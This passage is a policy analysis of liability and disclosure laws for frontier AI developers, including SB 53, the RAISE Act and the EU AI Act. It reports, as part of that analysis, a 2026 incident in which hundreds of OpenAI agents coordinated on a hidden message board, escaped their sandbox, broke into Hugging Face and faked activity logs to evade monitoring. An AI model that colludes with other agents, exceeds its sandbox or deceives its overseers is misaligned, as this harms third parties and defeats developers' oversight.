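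CSIS ranks a federal database of AI incidents ahead of any government backing, because neither insurers nor the state can price the risk without records of what goes wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that the data is needed but have much less faith in insurers. They think regulators lost about twenty years in cybersecurity by waiting for insurers to collect information that the law could have required companies to report.

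## How published information changes a company's conduct

Publication makes a developer more careful only if somebody reads what it published and then does something the developer would rather avoid.

### From publication to precaution

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which draws on a study of eighteen disclosure policies, describes this process as an "action cycle". (This is the economist David Weil, not Gabriel Weil.) A company publishes facts that the law requires. Users, meaning anyone who might act on the facts, change their behaviour in response. The company notices, works out why, and changes its conduct. The cycle can break at any step, or it can finish without doing any good. For example, food labels might lead shoppers to choose cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease.

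People use information when it matters to them, reaches them as they make a decision, and is easy to understand. Los Angeles restaurants must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance, where diners decide whether to go in. American employers must give workers data sheets about hazardous chemicals, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and a worker who understood everything might still have no other job to go to. For the information to change a company's conduct, the company must also be able to detect how users respond and have a reason to care. Fung and colleagues studied eight such policies in detail and judged that only two, restaurant grades and corporate financial reports, had become a major part of companies' decisions.

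A company may also act before anyone responds to its report, because it can foresee the embarrassment. And preparing the report can inform the company itself. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said they had never before paid attention to their total pollution.

### One percent of sales

The developer in the running example keeps half of its sales revenue as profit, so it would have to lose $400 million of sales to lose $200 million of profit, the yearly cost of the precaution. It sells $40 billion a year, and

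*$400 million ÷ $40 billion = 1%*

If the developer cares only about profit, it will therefore buy the precaution when admitting it lacks one would cost at least 1% of its sales every year. If it sees only a 1 in 5 chance that anyone will notice, the loss if they do must be at least 5% of sales. Strict liability already makes the precaution worth $25 million a year to the developer, which would lower the 1% threshold to 0.875%.

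This threshold is the same whether the accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. That is an advantage over liability, where the pressure stops growing once the harm exceeds the developer's assets. But nothing keeps the pressure in proportion to the danger. A developer could lose 5% of its sales over a rude chatbot and none over a missing safeguard against catastrophe.

### Who might act on the information

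Customers have the most direct influence on the developer but little financial reason to use it. Suppose the trillion-dollar loss would fall evenly on about 330 million Americans, at about $3,000 each. Halving a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of losing $3,000 is worth $1.50 a year, and few people would give up a slightly better model for that. A customer who switched to a rival would not gain even the $1.50, because one departure hardly changes the developer's behaviour and the customer would still be exposed to its accidents.

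Disclosure works better against product defects than against harm to third parties. Customers who read that a model gives dangerous medical advice can protect themselves by switching. When the harm falls on strangers, disclosure works only if some customers care enough about them to switch. Not many need to, since losing 1% of sales is enough to change a company's conduct, but a hospital that has built a model into its daily work will find switching expensive.

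Investors can sell their shares, vote against directors or refuse to invest more. They stand to lose a company worth about $200 billion to them, so the precaution is worth $100 million a year to them, half its cost. Well-informed shareholders who own nothing else might therefore tell the developer not to buy it. But if shareholders own a share of the whole economy and would bear another $200 billion of the damage through their other investments, the precaution would be worth $200 million a year to them, and they would break even.

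Employees can understand a technical disclosure better than almost anyone, and they can quit, protest or talk to journalists. They face the same danger as the rest of the public, and their savings may be in the company's shares. Skilled staff also have some bargaining power. If a developer had to pay 4,000 researchers an extra $50,000 a year each to stay at a company they thought reckless, the raises would cost as much as the precaution. But employees often know about their company's weaknesses already, so publication mainly gives them an official statement to compare with what they see at work.

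Rival developers also have a reason to read what a company publishes, because a catastrophe at one company would probably bring strict regulation for all of them. A rival that already takes the precaution can advertise the difference, and one that doesn't can adopt it. But publication can also reduce spending on safety, since a careful developer may stop spending the $200 million if it learns that nobody else does.

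An AI catastrophe would harm journalists and campaign groups no more than other citizens, but their job is to find and explain dangers. They can turn a long technical document into a story that customers, employees and politicians will notice. Without them, most of those people would never learn what the developer had published.

Legislators and regulators risk being blamed for a disaster, and they are the only readers who can order the developer to take the precaution. Even the prospect of such an order can be enough. If publishing the gap in its safeguards raised the yearly chance of a law that would cost the developer $20 billion by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $200 million a year. (Courts and insurers also use disclosures, but their power over the developer depends on liability.)

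### Mines, drinking water and fracking

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required mining companies to include their safety records in the reports they file for investors, although the government already published the same records on a website. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company told investors about an "imminent danger order" as when the order appeared only on the government website.

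Investors evidently responded to facts that were already available to them, so the place where a company must publish information can matter as much as the content. But because the victims in this case were the companies' own workers, the study is weaker evidence about harm to people outside the companies.

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to report any violations of drinking-water standards to their customers every year. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that the larger ones, which had to mail the reports, reduced their total violations by 30–44%. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the work to the whole country. It matched suppliers on either side of the size limits that determine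 how they must deliver their reports, and compared them before and after the rule. Health-related violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least the four years observed.

Customers probably did not cause this improvement, because nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies. Political pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect did not vary with the income or politics of the people served. Baker and colleagues think the suppliers most likely learned from measuring and reporting their own performance, though they could not test this directly. Their data are imperfect, since federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations. Unlike AI disclosures, the reports also had the advantage of clear legal limits, which the government had already set for each contaminant.

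The best evidence on harm to outsiders comes from fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock and brings up large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. From 2010, states began to require operators to publish each well's location, operator and fluid chemicals. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, used differences in when states adopted these rules to study their effect. They combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and streams from 2006 to 2019, and compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it. The measurements came from public monitoring stations, so operators could not improve the results by changing what they reported.

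After the rules took effect, concentrations of salts associated with fracking fell by 9–14%. The fall in bromide, one of the four salts measured, was generally not statistically significant. Salt levels normally rise three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces the most wastewater, and these peaks shrank by 22%. Operators also had fewer spills. They drilled slightly fewer wells, but production at those they drilled did not change, so most of the improvement came from more careful work.

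Bonetti and colleagues also traced how the pressure arose. Local news coverage, protests and volunteering at anti-fracking groups increased after the rules began. Water quality improved most in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. The rules required operators to list the chemicals they put into a well but not the contents of the wastewater that came out, which was usually the bigger source of pollution. Operators handled the wastewater better anyway, apparently because people were watching them.

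Fracking also resembles AI in that harm can be hard to trace to one company. When several companies drill in the same area, it is very hard to prove whose well polluted a stream, and courts often dismiss the claims. Disclosure rules improved water quality even though lawsuits were weak, but the improvement was modest, and the water was usually well within toxicity limits even before the rules.

### When companies report on themselves

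The most famous disclosure rule is also the hardest to evaluate. After a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed people living nearby, Congress required American factories to publish their toxic emissions every year. According to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), the database was meant to help neighbours, consumers and environmental activists pressure polluters. Reported emissions fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools.

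Nobody recorded toxic emissions before the disclosure programme began in 1987, so the trends before and after can't be compared. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries and concluded that publicity could explain at most part of the fall in emissions. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, as other laws required, also released fewer toxic ones. Toxic emissions were lower in states that had set their own reduction targets, which suggests that publication worked mainly by giving state and local governments data to act on. Earlier studies had found that share prices fell when the figures came out, but Bui found no significant effect for oil companies after correcting a statistical error in those studies.

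Some of the reported decline may never have happened. The companies estimated their own emissions, and the EPA checked only about 50 plants at a time. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings. They also checked the numbers' first digits, because in many sets of measurements more numbers begin with 1 than with 2, more with 2 than with 3, and so on. The monitor readings followed this kind of pattern, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurately.

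Greenhouse gases provide a better test, because about 6,200 American facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010 and the EPA did not publish the figures until 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared them with Canadian facilities, which had been publishing theirs since 2004. The American ones cut emissions by 7.9% after publication, but showed no significant response while they were reporting only to the EPA. (This second finding is less certain, because Tomar had to estimate what they had emitted before 2010.)

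Tomar found that facilities were comparing themselves with their competitors. Facilities that turned out to be dirtier than their peers later made larger cuts, and differences within industries narrowed by 20–31%. Cuts were also larger in places whose senators favoured action on climate change, so fear of new laws probably contributed. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the public. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* attributes a similar cut, of 7%, at power plants in the same programme to public or shareholder pressure, because the effect was stronger at publicly traded companies. Publication seems to have reduced emissions, but it is uncertain whose reaction the companies were anticipating.

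### Accidents that have never happened

Mine injuries, unsafe tap water and carbon dioxide emissions occur every year, so people who read about them can see whether a company is improving. They would learn almost nothing from a record of AI catastrophes, because a developer would probably have a perfect record after a decade whether or not it had reduced its risk. A developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer that has halved that risk has a 99.5% chance.

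AI disclosures must describe precautions and test results, and outsiders must judge how much these reduce the risk. That is harder than reading an injury rate, but evidence from fracking suggests it is possible. Fracking operators disclosed what they put into their wells, and the public reacted even though it could rarely trace harm to a particular operator. There are also only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a few specialists could read everything they publish.

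Warning incidents are easier to count. The break-ins of 2026 showed that agents sometimes escape from tests, and a yearly number of escapes would be more like a mine's injury record. But the developer that reported the most escapes might be the one that looked hardest for them. Doctors made a similar objection in the late 1990s, when a national committee proposed that American hospitals publish serious medical errors. They argued that physicians would hide mistakes to avoid liability, according to *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of Fung and colleagues' book. Congress did not pass the proposal.

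The same chapter lists six conditions under which disclosure works best, and catastrophic AI risk meets some of them poorly. People should agree on how to measure improvement, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to cause a disaster. It should also be acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded gasoline, which Congress banned rather than labelled because legislators were unwilling to leave some children exposed. Finally, users should be able to make better choices, as diners do when they avoid a restaurant with a C grade, but third parties can't choose to be exposed only to careful AI developers.

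If a disclosure rule reduced the developer's risk by even 10%, within the range of effects found in other industries, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, enough to justify a lot of paperwork. But those effects were all for harms that people could measure, so applying them to AI is at best an optimistic guess.

### Unread documents and gaming

The best-known general critique of disclosure rules is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that people seldom read, understand or use the information disclosed to them, and that lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because they look cheap. This is a strong objection to any policy that relies on ordinary customers studying an AI developer's safety documents. It is weaker where specialists or competitors read the disclosures, as they did with fracking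 and greenhouse gases.

Gaming is at least as serious a problem, because it can happen even when people read a company's disclosures. The greenhouse gas programme generally covered only plants that emitted more than 25,000 tons a year. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) reports that companies with plants on both sides of this limit lowered emission rates at the plants above it and raised them at the plants below. Fung and colleagues describe "paper reductions", in which factories reported less toxic pollution after changing how they estimated it. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found in their research on the toxics inventory that large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the especially harmful ones.

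An AI developer could do something similar by improving its results on the tests it publishes without reducing the worst dangers. It might also keep its riskiest work in models or uses that the rule does not cover. Broader rules and independent measurement make both harder. Some of the most convincing evidence for disclosure comes from rivers, and it is convincing partly because the government was already testing them.

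### The climate analogy

The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), written by experts advising California on AI policy, suggested that outside risk assessments could have given fossil-fuel companies better incentives. In comments on the draft, Weil and Arnold (2025) reply that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades and that this did not align the companies' interests with society's. The companies and their customers still did not have to pay for the damage from burning fuel, so Weil and Arnold favour a carbon price for fossil fuels and liability for AI. Fung and colleagues also consider global warming a poor fit for disclosure, because the underlying problem is overuse of a shared resource rather than a lack of information.

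The analogy to climate change is persuasive for general knowledge of a danger, since everyone can know that an industry is dangerous without any company having a reason to stop. But a factory's neighbours, competitors and senators cannot learn from general climate science how that factory compares with others. When the government published that information, emissions did fall, by about 8%, though that is far too little to solve the problem. A rule requiring each AI developer to describe its own safeguards would produce information more like the factory figures than like general climate science.

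Weil and Arnold accept that disclosure can prepare for later action by providing evidence for regulators or lawsuits, which is one of the main arguments its supporters make. The toxics inventory is a fairly good example, since states apparently used its data to regulate more strictly. The greenhouse gas programme is less encouraging. The EPA built it largely to inform future climate rules, at a time when a national price on emissions had considerable support. That support had mostly gone by the time the first reports came in, and Congress did not pass the law that the data was meant to inform. The climate analogy is therefore as awkward for Weil and Arnold as it is for supporters of transparency. Decades of public knowledge did not produce a strong carbon price, and the new AI liability laws that Weil and Arnold want would also have to get through legislatures.

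Disclosure can also hold a company to its own promises. Suppose the developer announces that it will take the $200 million precaution. The announcement costs almost nothing, but if the developer later drops the precaution, employees can point to the broken promise, and journalists have a simpler story than a dispute about the probability of an accident. The promise is stronger if the law requires the company to keep it, as SB 53 does. But that law's cap of $1 million per violation is small beside the cost of the precaution, so the main deterrent would have to be damage to the developer's reputation. A company that expects to be held to its words also has a reason to choose vague ones, such as "We will use appropriate safeguards," which the developer could honor without spending the $200 million.

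## What the frontier AI disclosure laws require and have produced

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. None sets a level of safety the framework must reach. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so California has the only American record of compliance so far.

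### Three versions of one law

New York and Illinois copied much of the text of California's law, including its thresholds for computing power (10²⁶ operations) and yearly revenue ($500 million) and almost all of its definition of catastrophic risk. Outside analysts put only a handful of models above the computing threshold in October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The table compares the three state acts using AGORA's copy of the California act, the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, and the account of the Illinois act in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

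| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start a year later |
| Safety framework | Large developers describe how they approach ten topics | Same topics, described "in detail" | As in California |
| Report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
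| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents | No provision | As in California |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Same |
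| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Who can sue | Attorney General; staff can sue over retaliation | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York and Illinois also make large developers register their owners and contact details with the state and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. A developer that fails to register owes $1,000 a day, a very small amount for a frontier company.

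### What the documents must contain

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects model weights from theft. The developer must describe its approach to each topic but can choose what that approach is. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply.

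Developers have the same freedom in describing risk thresholds. One developer might write that it will withhold any model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. Another might write that it will consider further safeguards if a model "meaningfully increases" biological risk. Both statements describe a threshold, but outsiders could check only the first. New York's requirement of detail may rule out the vaguest descriptions, though nobody will know until a regulator or court applies it. None of the three states would require the developer in the running example to take the $200 million precaution, or to disclose that it had considered and rejected it.

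The report that accompanies a new model is more informative. Much of it is basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators complies by saying so. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer whose own tests show that a model can help to build a weapon can't lawfully report the opposite. The developer can publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

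A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets or security without asking permission. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years.

This public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to someone outside the company. For models used internally, a large developer instead sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of their catastrophic risk. The summaries are normally due every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the developer needs the state's agreement. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. This is a significant gap, because one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so there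 was no report on it for the public to read.

### Which incidents count

All three laws use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

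Under this definition, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights unless the theft led to an injury. Nor would it have to report that an escaped agent had destroyed $900 million of equipment, if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived the developer. (The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage.) Only deception by a model is reportable before anyone has suffered harm, so the laws miss many of the warning incidents from which regulators could learn most.

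### Promises a developer can rewrite

The strongest provision in each of the three laws requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the developer in the running example writes the $200 million precaution into its framework and then skips it, the state can prove a violation without showing that anyone was harmed.

But the developer can rewrite the framework. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the statutes do not forbid changes that weaken the framework. A developer that wants to save the $200 million can therefore delete the promise first and then drop the precaution, as long as it publishes its justification. That might be embarrassing, but companies have loosened their commitments anyway. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened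 or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The penalties for breaking a promise that is still in force are small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.5% of the precaution's yearly cost, and the developer makes that much in sales every 13 minutes. Skipping the precaution would cost as much as taking it only if the Attorney General won the maximum penalty for 200 violations a year. In New York or Illinois it would take 68 violations, because the penalty for each later violation can be up to $3 million. If all three states punished the same repeat violation, the developer would owe at most $7 million.

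The total penalty would be higher if a court counted each day without the precaution as a separate violation, but SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximum penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, before the amendment cut them by 90%. At the original maximums, eight violations a year would have cost more than the precaution.

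California and New York also apply these penalties only to large developers. For example, a company with a frontier model and $400 million of revenue must publish a report on each new model and report incidents, but the acts set no fine for failing to do so.

### Auditors and insiders

A state official who reads a framework cannot easily tell whether the developer follows it. Illinois tries to solve this with a yearly audit. The auditor must report on whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, any material departures, and the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

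An audit of this kind can catch a developer that promises a precaution and does not take it. It is much less useful when the developer promised only "appropriate safeguards", because that leaves hardly anything to check. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. AI auditing also barely exists as a profession. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the audit duty starts in 2028 to give the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

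Audits were contentious in the other two states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

Employees can see things that an annual auditor may miss. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a covered employee who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But covered employees are only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers that a precaution is missing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower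 law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. New York's act contains no whistleblower protections.

### Stricter duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure. It applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, whereas the American laws only require developers to describe any tests they run. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

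European law also covers more kinds of harm than the state laws. CSIS notes that both address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but European law adds dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

A code of practice from July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply with the act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to, but the act's duties bind non-signatories too. Signatories commit to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, to bring in independent evaluators except in certain cases, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been injured. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify. Most of this information goes to the Commission's AI Office, which can order changes, rather than to the public.

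The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the running example, 3% is $1.2 billion, or six times the cost of the precaution. If the developer believed that skipping the precaution carried more than a 1 in 6 chance each year of the maximum fine, taking the precaution would be cheaper.

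That calculation assumes the Commission would treat skipping this precaution as a breach, but the act leaves room to argue about which measures are adequate. Four months is also very little time for a case to end in a fine. Still, the European maximum fine, unlike the American maximums, is large enough to affect a frontier developer's decisions.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

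On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The task force attached no penalty to its October demand that developers disclose incidents immediately.

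If the companies honor the accord, outside auditors will be in place a year before Illinois requires them. The Illinois audits will produce a public document, but the findings of the accord's auditors will become public only if the companies or the government choose to publish them.

The administration has meanwhile worked against the state laws, which are legally binding. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

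A state can let developers follow federal incident-reporting standards instead of its own if the federal ones are at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal standards to include outside audits. The federal standards can be mere guidance, but a developer that chooses to follow them and fails to comply violates state law. A voluntary federal standard could therefore become enforceable, although neither the accord nor the task force's demand seems detailed enough to qualify.

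### California's first year

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53, but the law did not apply. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems, and some 700 of them had joined the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

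KQED gives two reasons for the gap: nobody was killed or injured, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to dispute, because SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in an independent report that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring. The state could still argue that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the definition is badly drawn if specialists can disagree about whether hundreds of rogue agents attacking another company are a reportable incident.

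New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of an incident, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements, but California would probably need a new statute, because SB 53's yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of an incident.

The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let in METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, on restrictive terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked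 a German website. Voluntary disclosure revealed a good deal, but OpenAI set its limits, and they excluded matters that a regulator would have wanted to know about.

Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported. California's first yearly summary, with anonymous and combined figures, is not due before 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

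The public record is a little better, since the leading developers do publish frameworks and reports on new models. But the major companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as the preamble to SB 53 acknowledges, so these documents are weak evidence that the law changed anything. The law contributes by making it harder for a company to stop publishing or to ignore what it wrote.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied it. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but argued that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute shows how much a developer gains from loose drafting, since it is the first to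 interpret the framework it wrote.

No penalty under California's SB 53 is widely known. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on much older law instead. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce.

### Too weak or too costly

Some critics predicted these problems before the law had been tested. The day after the signing, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 required reports of hacking only after physical harm, and that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (January 2026) compared the act with a set of principles for AI governance and concluded that it offers "disclosure of intentions" where the principles call for proven capabilities and verified compliance. This is a fair description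 of the framework, which mostly describes what a developer plans to do, but a little harsh on the model reports, which must include results.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill and have since called for a stronger SB 53.

Newsom's administration now wants to go well beyond disclosure. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November under which the state would write baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards, widen incident reporting, and be able to order a dangerous model shut down. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. To build up a supply of AI safety checkers, Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework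 for organizations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The new recommendations are not law, and some of them resemble what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The paper concedes that California must make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. This concession matters because SB 53, which was meant to gather evidence, failed to do so in the most important case of its first year. The evidence that moved Newsom's advisers came largely from events that the law did not require anyone to report.

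Other critics think the states have done too much. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that a few large Democratic states are imposing costly rules on the whole country and will hamper American innovation. They have a point about the laws' national reach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, also thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard. But the laws are so similar that a developer can meet most of the requirements with one set of documents, which makes the usual complaint about a patchwork of state rules less persuasive here.

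Not all supporters of free markets agree with Frazier and Thierer. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 because it covers few companies and follows existing standards, but says its definition of a frontier model needs work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

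The complaint that such laws are premature is weaker now than it was in 2024. That year, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because the dangers were "hypothetical". Two years later, AI agents were breaking into other companies' servers. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret their opposition. Khanna would prefer a federal regulator, which is reasonable, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

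The complaint about cost is hard to assess without figures on compliance costs. The burden on large developers is probably light, because the laws mostly require documents these companies were already producing. For the same reason, the laws are unlikely to have made them much more careful.

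## Which instrument brings more knowledge of the risk to light

A law that hardly changes how careful developers are may still be worth having if it exposes facts about the danger. Someone first has to discover those facts, usually by testing a model. The developer then has to disclose them, and outsiders need a way to check that the disclosure is accurate and complete. Liability and disclosure rules affect all of these steps, sometimes for the worse.

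### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A company that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to find out how likely it is. Suppose the developer in the running example thinks there is a 20% chance that the yearly probability of a trillion-dollar accident is 1 in 1,000, and an 80% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The $200 million precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year in the dangerous case and $50 million in the safer one. The average is $140 million, so the precaution isn't worth buying without more information. A test that revealed the true risk would let the developer buy the precaution only in the dangerous case, for a net benefit of $300 million. Because that case has a 20% chance of being the true one, the test is worth $60 million a year to society.

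A strictly liable developer that could pay for all the harm would also value the test at $60 million. A developer with only $50 billion would value it at nothing, because the precaution would be worth at most $25 million to it whatever the test showed. Inability to pay therefore removes the reason to investigate as well as the reason to take care.

Under negligence, a developer's incentive to test for risks depends on whether courts judge it by what it knew or by what it should have found out. If they judge it by what it knew, a developer that never ran a test can argue that a precaution looked too expensive for the risk it knew about. If it runs the test and gets a bad result, it loses that argument and must take the precaution or expect to pay damages for an accident.

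| Rule | Yearly value of the test to a developer that could pay $1 trillion | Yearly value to a developer with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $60 million | $0 |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | –$40 million | –$10 million |
| Negligence, judged by what the test would have shown | $160 million | $0 |

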